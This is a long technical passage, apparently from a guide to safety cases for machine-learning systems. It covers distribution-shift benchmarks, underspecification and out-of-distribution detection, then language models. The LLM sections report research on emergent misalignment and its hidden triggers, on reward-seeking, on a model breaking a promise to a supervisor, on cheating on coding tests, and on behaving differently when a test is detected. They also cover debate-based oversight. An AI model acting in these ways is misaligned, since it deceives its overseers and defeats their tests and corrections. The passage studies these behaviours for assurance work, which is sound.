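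### Comparisons on tabular data

Real shifts are less clear-cut than a jump from 100 to 200 km/h, and holding out rows at random conceals them. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that splits each one according to its use. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, but a bank that wants to block new fraud has to test on transactions later than the training data. A grouped split keeps all the rows from one source together, so the test rows come from, for example, a hospital absent from the training data. For the tyre-noise classifier, this would mean holding out whole road surfaces, which is the test C5 needs.

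The choice of split can change which technique looks best. In one study, researchers used random splits on two datasets that needed grouped splits, and the resulting model rankings agreed only partly with the correct ones. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other.

The study compared 11 models, including linear models, tree ensembles, neural networks and pretrained tabular models. The pretrained models were significantly better than the others on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They performed worse than tuned trees and neural networks on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Their apparent weakness on temporal data was mainly an effect of size, since 57% of the temporal datasets were that large, compared with 8%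 of the rest. Several of the researchers also develop pretrained tabular models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

This ranking was partly out of date three months later. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on the benchmark overall. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but the new model matched its best rival on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. On some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier, which the benchmark's own procedure removes, so that comparison is not quite like for like. The company credits architectural changes and synthetic training tables tuned towards grouped data, among other things, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

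*Seldon TFM family* (2026) presented a model that came second among 42 entries on the 103 datasets with random splits, but fourth across all 142 datasets. Its developers focus on random splits because their models do not represent temporal or grouped structure. A safety case that cites a leaderboard should therefore cite the results for the kind of split that matches the system's intended use.

Rankings do not show how much performance a model loses. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for nine pretrained models in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, though two of the models needed too much memory for the largest dataset. The datasets came from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

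| Task | What differs in the shifted test data | Training rows | Ordinary test rows | Shifted test rows | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Southern US states | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 | Smallest |
| Who repays a home-equity loan | Share of each outcome | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 | Intermediate |
| Which children have high blood lead | Household poverty level | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 | Largest |

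Loza and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. It fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 on shifted data. The size of the drop depended more on the kind of shift than on which of the nine models was used, and they conclude that pretrained tabular models have no inherent robustness to distribution shift. Models that scored higher on ordinary data also tended to score higher on shifted data, as was already known for older techniques.

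Some of these losses are hard to tell from chance, since random error alone is about 0.03 with the 278 ordinary test rows in the loan task. ROC-AUC also ignores the decision threshold. A shift that makes every wet road sound slightly more like a dry one could keep the scores in the same order but still push many wet roads across the "dry" threshold. A safety case therefore needs the rate of dangerous errors at the threshold the system will use.

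### Comparisons on images

Image researchers have studied natural shifts for longer. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) traces the usual tests to ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to photographs at several levels of severity. ImageNet-R later added drawings and other renditions, and ObjectNet added unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer seems to have some effect on robustness, although early comparisons often used different training methods for each. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bai and colleagues that matched a transformer and a convolutional network for size and training. The two were equally robust to adversarial attacks, but the transformer was still better on corrupted images and deliberately difficult photographs. *On the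 Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In all six application areas, the transformers withstood corruption substantially better than the convolutional networks trained on the same data.

The training can have a much larger effect. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter transformer that learned from unlabelled images, and smaller networks trained to imitate it. The table compares two of the smaller networks with a conventional network that learned from labelled images. All three have between 86 and 89 million parameters.

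| Network | Training | Image width in pixels | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Labelled images | 256 | 89.3% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Convolutional | Imitating DINOv3 | 256 | 88.5% | 77.2% | 56.2% |
| Convolutional | Imitating DINOv3 | 512 | 89.2% | 78.2% | 61.3% |
| Transformer | Imitating DINOv3 | 512 | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |

Changing how the convolutional network was trained raised its accuracy on renditions by 20 points but slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Replacing it with a transformer that had the same teacher changed accuracy on renditions by less than two points. On ObjectNet, each change made a difference of just under three points. Image size also matters. The conventional network's accuracy on renditions dropped to 46.2% when the images were 512 pixels wide.

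These figures do not separate the effect of the training data from that of the training method, since both changed. Other experiments changed one at a time. *CNS-Bench* (2025) used a single transformer architecture and found that more labelled data improved robustness, and that learning from the same images without labels before fine-tuning improved it further. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) kept the model, the training method and the approximate amount of data the same, changed only the mixture of image styles, and tested the resulting models on sketches.

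| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of some classes but not the tested ones | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

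The pattern held for a convolutional network and two kinds of transformer, which suggests that the data mattered more than the architecture. The third row shows the risk of filling a gap in the training data only partly. The researchers suggest that the model learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the classes sketched in its training data. A road classifier trained on a new surface only in dry weather could likewise learn that the surface itself means "dry".

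CLIP's well-known robustness has a similar explanation. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that renditions make up at least 7.9%, or about 16 million images, of a web dataset commonly used to train such models. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did much worse on renditions. This suggests that the original model handled renditions more by learning from many examples of them than by generalising to an unfamiliar style.

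The training data therefore explain more of the difference under changes of image style than the kind of network does. A claim that a large pretrained model is robust to such changes should be based on what its training data contain, and an applicant who cannot inspect those data has little support for it. In the tyre-noise case, this evidence would belong under G3, the claim about the training data, rather than G4.1, the claim about the technique. Success on artificial shifts is also weak evidence of success on real ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones.

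### A small loss is not the same as good performance

Some techniques lose little accuracy when the data changes because they had little to begin with. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained 12 networks of four kinds to classify American school portraits as male or female. The 37,921 portraits date from 1905 to 2013. They also tested nine pretrained networks in which they replaced only the final layer. They trained each network on all the portraits up to a certain year and tested it on later ones.

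The two best convolutional networks averaged about 92.8% accuracy on portraits from their last training period and 79% on later ones, a loss of almost 14 points. The smallest fully connected network lost only about 7 points, from 69.3% to 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti argue that convolutional networks rely on fine details, such as those around the eyes, that separate the classes well in one period but change with time. They call the fully connected network the steadiest, but it is the worse choice for most uses because it was still 17 points less accurate on the later portraits. The convolutional networks lost their advantage only for the most distant years, when every network's accuracy was close to chance.

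The pretrained networks lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the technique, because the kinds of network differed in capacity, and the smallest convolutional networks also lost less than the larger ones. In a third experiment, the networks sorted scientific papers by subject, all using the same pretrained representation of the text. The four kinds of network scored within a point of each other and lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points over time. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate under the shift as well as the change from the ordinary test.

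### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models of the same kind can also behave differently on data unlike the training data, even if they were trained on the same data and have the same test score. In these cases, which researchers call underspecification, the training data don't determine a single solution, so the one that training finds depends on something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights.

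Suppose a model estimates the noise level from two microphone readings, x₁ and x₂, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data, both microphones always read the correct level, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Because the two inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, and w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run from (0.5, −0.5) therefore ends at (1, 0), and a run from (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1).

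Both models pass every ordinary test without error. If mud covers the second microphone and lowers its reading by 6 decibels, the first model is unaffected, but the second is wrong by the full 6 decibels. In general, a model that gives the second microphone a weight of w₂ has an error of 6·w₂ decibels, so the spread in error between training runs is six times the spread in w₂. Only a test in which the microphones disagree can reveal this spread.

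*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in practical systems from many fields, models that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) gave different results on stress tests. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained sets of models to fit the same data but behave differently on shifted data, and argues that choosing among them requires additional assumptions or expertise.

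The problem is not universal. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real shifts, reports an average standard deviation between repeated training runs of 2.6 percentage points under shift and 2.0 on ordinary data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. *WILDS* suggests that the spread stayed small because each dataset provides training data from several sources. Changing the seed also made little difference in the TableShift benchmark, across five models and three datasets. A team therefore has to measure the spread for its own task.

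The team can retrain the model several times with different seeds and different samples of the training data, then test every version on ordinary and shifted data. For tyre noise, the team should resample whole drives instead of single clips. Changing the seed alone is not enough because, according to the 2020 study, its own seed-based experiments underestimate the problem.

The number of runs determines what the team can claim, by the same calculation as for a held-out test without failures. At 95% confidence, five passes show only that at most about 45% of all retrained models would fail a given criterion, ten passes that at most 26% would, and 29 that at most 10% would. The corresponding claim for the road classifier might be:

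> Claim (training algorithm): In 29 training runs with new seeds and resampled drives, every model outputs "dry" for at most 1% of recordings from non-dry roads whose surfaces were held out of training.

The team should also report the worst result and the standard deviation across runs. Some of the variation between runs is only test noise. With 3,000 test recordings and a true error of 2%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.26 percentage points, so test noise alone would not explain a spread of 2 points between runs.

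Only one of these models will go into the car, and for the conditions in the test, only its own result counts. But a large spread between the models shows that the data do not determine behaviour under this kind of shift. A good result may therefore be luck that does not extend to similar, untested conditions, and the next retraining could produce a bad model.

Some techniques have no random seed. For example, linear regression with a penalty on large weights always finds the same solution. In the microphone example, that solution is very close to (0.5, 0.5), so the mud causes an error of about 3 decibels in every run. This repeatability is an inherent property of the technique, and it makes evidence easier to carry over from one training run to the next. However, it shows only that the technique always chooses the same solution when several fit the training data.

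### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A team that cannot ensure correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs may still be able to detect those inputs and switch the system to a safe fallback. König and colleagues list several detection methods, which use the network's confidence, the input's distance from the training data in feature space, or a learned prototype for "unknown". They report no detection rates, but the mathematics is enough to see that these signals behave differently.

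A network usually computes its confidence with the softmax function. With two classes and a gap g between their scores, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Far from the training data, a ReLU network's scores change linearly with distance, so the gap usually keeps growing, and the network becomes more confident as inputs get less like those it was trained on. If the gap grows by 0.2 per decibel, the confidence is 88% at 10 decibels and 99.995% at 50.

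The variance of a Gaussian process behaves in the opposite way. With k(x) for the kernel values between an input x and the training examples, K for those among the examples, and s² for the noise variance, it is

σ²(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Far from the training data, k(x) approaches zero and the variance rises to its initial value, K(x, x). This holds for every trained model with a Gaussian kernel, so a safety case can claim it as an inherent property.

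But the variance does not show how wrong the prediction is. In the braking example, suppose the engineers set the initial standard deviation to that of the training distances, 32.4 metres. At 200 km/h, the 95% interval runs from −25 to 102 metres, although the true distance is 400 metres. The engineers should use the large variance as a reason to reject the prediction, not as an estimate of its error.

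The distance to the nearest prototype has no upper limit, so it can distinguish slightly unusual inputs from absurd ones. The certified radius cannot, because for any input on the line through the two prototypes and beyond the dry one, it is always half the distance between them, even if the input is a thousand decibels away.

The table applies three signals to the two-band road classifier, whose dry prototype at 100 km/h is (40, 20). In this invented comparison, the network's score gap is 0.5 for every decibel the high band is below 26. The Gaussian process has a single training example at the prototype, a kernel width of 6 decibels and no noise.

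| Recording | Features | Network's confidence in "dry" | Distance to dry prototype | Variance, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dry road | (41, 23) | 82% | 3.2 | 24% |
| Sound unlike either class | (60, 20) | 95% | 20 | 100% |
| Dead microphone | (0, 0) | 99.9998% | 45 | 100% |
| New wet surface that sounds dry | (40.5, 21) | 92% | 1.1 | 3% |

The network's confidence is higher for the dead microphone than for the real dry road. Distance and variance both show that the second and third recordings are unlike the training data, and with its threshold of 6 decibels, AGLVQ labels both "not dry".

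All three signals miss the new wet surface. If a wet road and a dry road produce the same features, any check that uses only those features must give the same result for both. To detect the wet road, the car needs other information, such as data from a spray sensor or a camera. A neural network can create the same problem internally by mapping different inputs to similar features, so a distance measured inside a network is reliable only if the features preserve the differences that matter.

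Disagreement between models is another signal, and a team that has already retrained its model many times can measure it with little extra work. The two microphone models disagree by 6 decibels as soon as mud covers one microphone. But models with the same inductive bias can agree on a wrong prediction. A hundred decision trees trained on the braking data would all predict about 100 metres at 200 km/h, or less if a tree's sample left out the fastest runs.

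A detector's measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input in its test, and even a detector with a good rate can raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar recordings and 5% of familiar ones, and one recording in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 recordings, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flags 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. That would be acceptable in the tyre-noise system but not in an emergency braking system.

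## Language models: what the training method lets one argue

Almost every prompt a large language model receives is new, so a safety case for one depends heavily on generalisation. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.

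For a language model, the technique is the whole sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), and the property that matters is often how the model behaves rather than how accurate it is. For example, a company might want to claim that its coding assistant will not insert security flaws without telling the user. Pretraining reduces prediction errors, fine-tuning makes outputs more similar to examples, and RL raises the grader's scores. An argument from the technique has to show how these three effects carry over to behaviour in situations that the training did not include.

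### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 preregistered questions. The 6% is the fairer estimate, because Betley's team did not select those questions after seeing the results.

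When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour disappeared. The model had apparently generalised from the intention behind the code rather than the code itself. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 still misbehaved after training on the course version if the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

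They found the same weakness in three proposed remedies. One is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions after training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The last column gives the share when the model was also instructed to format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Questions alone | Questions with the formatting instruction |
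|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger does not have to involve code. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous fish dishes. It then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

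A second remedy, further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, also left models that misbehaved when prompts resembled code. The third, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Similar statements then triggered that behaviour, even when they meant the opposite. All three remedies reduce misconduct and may be worth using, but a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that they have removed it. The team also has to test prompts that resemble any bad data that might be in the training set.

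Emergent misalignment follows from only some fine-tuning runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be affected more severely, with a correlation of 0.67. This fits *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), where fine-tuning on insecure code worsened the conduct of all four large models tested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A safety case should therefore record the stopping point as part of the technique.

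Some of the evidence may depend on superficial features of the datasets. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to such features. A little good data had seemed to repair a model very quickly, but this rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found that models with the same misalignment rate could misbehave in different ways. A claim about the coding assistant should therefore specify the misconduct it rules out, just as the tyre-noise case specifies the false "dry".

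Some evidence suggests that the misconduct draws on something the model acquired in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without such fine-tuning raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. If these results hold up, engineers could examine the base model before fine-tuning and block the directions as a design-time measure, though they would still have to test for triggers.

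### Reinforcement learning and the grader

RL agents can also learn something other than what their developers intended. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. A language model could similarly learn to produce whatever the grader rewards instead of what the user or developer wants. The two strategies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so this is a case of the underspecification described in the previous section.

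Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell the strategies apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. The other set reverses the preferences. If the share of programs in a given style is R₁ when the grader prefers it and R₂ when the grader opposes it, the measure of reward-seeking is

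Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive value means the model's output favours the grader's preference over users'. The documents have to describe both preferences, because if they described only the grader's, the model might reasonably infer that users shared it.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the rise is unlikely to be just a result of later checkpoints absorbing documents better.

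In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, but 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, Δ rose from 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. Because the late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what the documents said about the grader, the 9% would be poor evidence of its honesty in a setting without a grader.

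Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its designers did not intend. A model that considers cheating on a test, but solves the task properly because it concludes that the grader would notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. But the two often occur together. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

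The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it does not show how o3 behaved after safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The models may really differ, or the method may have failed. Højmark and colleagues warn that a poor set of documents can produce a null result. Reward-seeking is therefore not established as an inherent property of RL, but a developer cannot assume that a given run is free of it.

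Broad generalisation can also be useful. OpenAI used RL to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction on realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects, and found evidence that the benefits spread beyond the training situations. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) independently replicated this on the small model GPT-OSS-20B, improving its results in held-out subjects and on separate alignment tests. The results for other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data were not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve. A developer could cite this work as a reason for choosing such training, but would have to measure the effect on its own model.

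### Which traits spread during training

A safety engineer would like to know before a training run which traits it will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and experiments across RL pipelines and models support it. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, presents the hypothesis that RL on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

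A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that training runs for 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the weight of every strategy that earns reward on the current task by 1.01. At the start, a habit suited to one kind of task has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If every step uses that kind of task, both weights grow equally and the ratio does not change. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit earns reward on only 10 steps and its weight grows by about 10%. The general strategy earns reward on all 1,000 steps and its weight grows about 21,000-fold, to about 19 times that of any one habit.

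In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. A similar effect in real training would complicate the usual advice to improve generalisation with more varied data. Variety helps only if it includes tasks where the grader's preferences differ from the developer's intentions but the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

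The calculation would equally favour the general strategy of doing what the user wants. If that strategy and reward-seeking earn the same reward on every task, training multiplies both by the same factor, and whichever was more common at the start remains so. The stages before RL would then decide which strategy is more common. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, studies this dependence on the starting point. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that RL changed the internal features of real models only slightly, and that adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement. This offers some support, because it suggests that RL mainly brings out what a model can already do. Other researchers argue that long RL training teaches new reasoning, so the question is still open.

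Experiments with simpler agents also suggest that generalisation depends on the training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that conspicuous features of the environment drove the generalisation. Developers cannot yet use this evidence to derive a limit on misconduct from a training plan, but it does indicate what to record in the safety case: the base model, the order of the training stages, the variety of the tasks and the known errors of the grader.

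### Why certificates and bounds transfer poorly

A certificate needs a measure of how much an input has changed, and text has no obvious one. Adding "never" to "take these tablets with alcohol" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. A model should respond differently to the first change but not to the second, so a limit on the number of changed words does not describe the property the developer wants.

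Networks represent words as lists of numbers, so one could measure the distance between those lists instead. But a small region around one word's numbers may contain no other word, so the certificate would cover no other input that a user could type. Language models also depend on attention, which has no straightforward Lipschitz limit. Even a valid certificate for the next word would only weakly support a claim about the model's conduct, which depends on hundreds of words and on the actions that follow.

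Developers can still certify robustness to changes that a program can list. Suppose a filter blocks a certain dangerous request, and an attacker inserts up to two words to get past it. If the system also checks every version of the incoming prompt with one or two words removed, one of the versions checked is the original request, so the system always blocks the prompt. For a prompt of 102 words, this takes 5,254 checks. The guarantee does not cover rewording or requests that the filter never recognised, and checking so many versions raises the risk of false alarms.

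None of the generalisation bounds for language models described earlier covers conduct. The bound by Zhu and colleagues could in principle cover it if a program could identify misconduct as reliably as it checks arithmetic. But that bound is far too loose for rare and serious misconduct, and it would apply only to prompts from the same source as the training tasks.

An assistant open to the public has no such fixed source of inputs. Users find new purposes for it, attackers look for prompts that make it fail, and an agent's own actions change the inputs it receives next. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when there are many users. If 1 in 10,000 conversations failed, a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 failures a day.

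Testing can be a source of distribution shift. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and therefore wrote its code in the user's preferred style. They selected the transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are not a sample of its behaviour in operation, and adding more tests of the same kind does not help.

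### A safety case that depends on generalisation

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Of these, the trustworthiness argument depends most directly on generalisation, because the system has to behave well in situations where it could do harm.

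*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed published sketch of such an argument. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debates in which one copy argues for an answer, another looks for weaknesses, and simulated human judges decide the outcome. The argument is that an agent that has learned to debate well will be honest in all but a small share, ε′, of cases.

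The generalisation premise is that the error rate will not rise above a somewhat higher limit, ε, during deployment. As evidence, Buhl and colleagues propose to continue the training while the agent works. Debates would assess every answer, and the developers would update the model after every k decisions. If the training objective is perfect and no single decision can cost more than ρ, theory limits the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

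ρ · k · √T

Ignoring the constant factor, with ρ = 1 and k = 10 this is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and it falls to 0.01 per decision over a million. The premise therefore does not require the model to generalise perfectly from its original training, because later training corrects it.

Correction comes too late for irreversible harm, and a model could behave well in every debate until it has an opportunity to cause such harm. The formula reflects this, because the limit becomes a million times larger if a single decision can do a million times more harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the agent to an offline data centre that the developers reset after each task, and use repeated debates to check its final paper. The sketch also assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and requires the developer to show that there are too few errors to cause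 an unacceptable outcome.

This is a good reply for the proposed use, but it makes much of the argument depend on the data centre's security instead of the training method. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the premise fails where a few errors can cause great harm, and that developers would then need guarantees against a model that only pretends to be aligned. They also have no reliable way to show that the model did not avoid highly rewarded strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Unless this can be shown, the limit ε′ has no support, and they do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument from the sketch.

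Reward-seeking threatens this argument less than it threatens one based on tests before deployment. A model whose only goal is to win debates would still give honest answers if every answer is debated and the judges reward the truth. If the company later stops the debates to save money, this reason to expect honesty no longer applies, so the safety case must require that the debates continue for as long as the model is in use.

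For less restricted uses, Carlsmith (2025) in *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls situations in which an AI system could successfully act against its developers "dangerous inputs". Carlsmith's proposed route to safe motivations begins with getting the system to follow instructions on safe inputs. Developers cannot freely test it on dangerous inputs, because a failed test could be the disaster they want to prevent. Evidence that it would behave well on them has to come from other situations, much as C5, the claim about tyre noise on new road surfaces, would have to rest on evidence from familiar ones.

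*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI because developers tend to write them after development, to justify deployment, whereas established safety practice uses them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A case written that late cannot influence the choice of training method. The debate sketch avoids this problem because it sets out the training method and the missing evidence before anyone has built the system.

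## Building the argument and deciding how much it counts

A team that writes its argument before training can still change the technique. Suppose a robot arm carries castings over a factory walkway. Eight sensors in the gripper measure the force at four pads, motor current, finger position, vibration and weight. Before the arm swings out, a classifier uses these readings to classify the grip as secure or loose. If the output is "loose", the arm puts the casting down and tries again. The dangerous error is to output "secure" for a loose grip, and the safety requirement allows this for at most 1 in 10,000 loose grips.

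### An argument for a tree ensemble

The team in this invented example chooses a random forest but lets each tree use only two of the eight sensors. The eight sensors form 28 pairs, and each pair gets four trees, so the forest has 112 trees. Each tree gives a score between 0 (secure) and 1 (loose), and the system outputs "secure" only if the average score is below 0.2.

The restriction inherently limits how much one wrong sensor reading can change the forest's average score. Each sensor belongs to seven pairs, so it feeds 28 of the 112 trees. If one sensor gives a wrong reading, the other 84 trees keep their scores and the score of each of the 28 changes by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most 28/112 = 0.25, however wrong the reading is and whatever data the team trained on. A loose grip that scores at least 0.45 with correct readings still scores at least 0.2 with any one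 reading wrong, so the output is still "loose".

A prototype classifier like the one for tyre noise has no such limit, because one wrong feature can move an input any distance from the prototype. But a tree's score jumps at every threshold, so the team cannot reuse the tyre-noise argument that the output changes gradually.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, provide an argument pattern in which a developer shows separately that a model performs well, is robust and is interpretable. With the weaknesses added, the argument for the forest could read:

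> Goal T1: The restricted forest is a suitable technique for recognising loose grips within the operating domain.
> Strategy S1: Argue over the strengths of the technique and the countermeasures for its weaknesses.
> Goal T2 (strength): One wrong reading changes the score by at most 0.25. (Solution: the proof, and a list of the sensors that each finished tree uses. Assumption A1: a fault in one sensor changes only one reading.)
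> Goal T3 (strength): The score for "loose" never rises when the force at a pad rises. (Solution: a constraint during training, and a check of every finished tree. Assumption A2: a firmer grip is never less secure.)
> Goal T4 (strength): Specialists can inspect the whole model. (Solution: their review of its 28 maps.)
> Goal T5 (weakness: jumps at thresholds): Noise of the expected size on all eight sensors does not turn "loose" into "secure". (Solution: worst-case scores for held-out grips.)
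> Goal T6 (weakness: no effects that involve three sensors): The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. (Solution: a comparison with an unrestricted forest.)
> Goal T7 (weakness: constant output outside the training range): The system treats any reading outside that range as "loose". (Solution: tests of the range check.)
> Link to the data argument: The training and test grips cover the castings, surfaces and temperatures in the operating domain.
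> Link to the test argument: At least 99% of held-out loose grips score 0.45 or more, and the final model outputs "secure" for at most 1 in 10,000 new loose grips.

T4 is realistic because the four trees for each pair of sensors add up to one map, which plots the score as height against the two readings. The 28 maps are the entire model, and a gripper specialist could check them for places where the score makes no physical sense.

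The maps also make T5 easy to check. For each map, a program finds the lowest score that the expected noise could produce, then averages the 28 results. The real score cannot be lower than this average. It will often be higher, because the worst readings for one map may not be the worst for another.

T6 could lead the team to change its choice of technique. The force needed for a secure grip could depend on weight and vibration together, an effect that involves three sensors. If an unrestricted forest makes far fewer errors on the validation data, the team should choose a different technique, because the protection against one faulty sensor reduces accuracy too much.

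### Finding the defeaters

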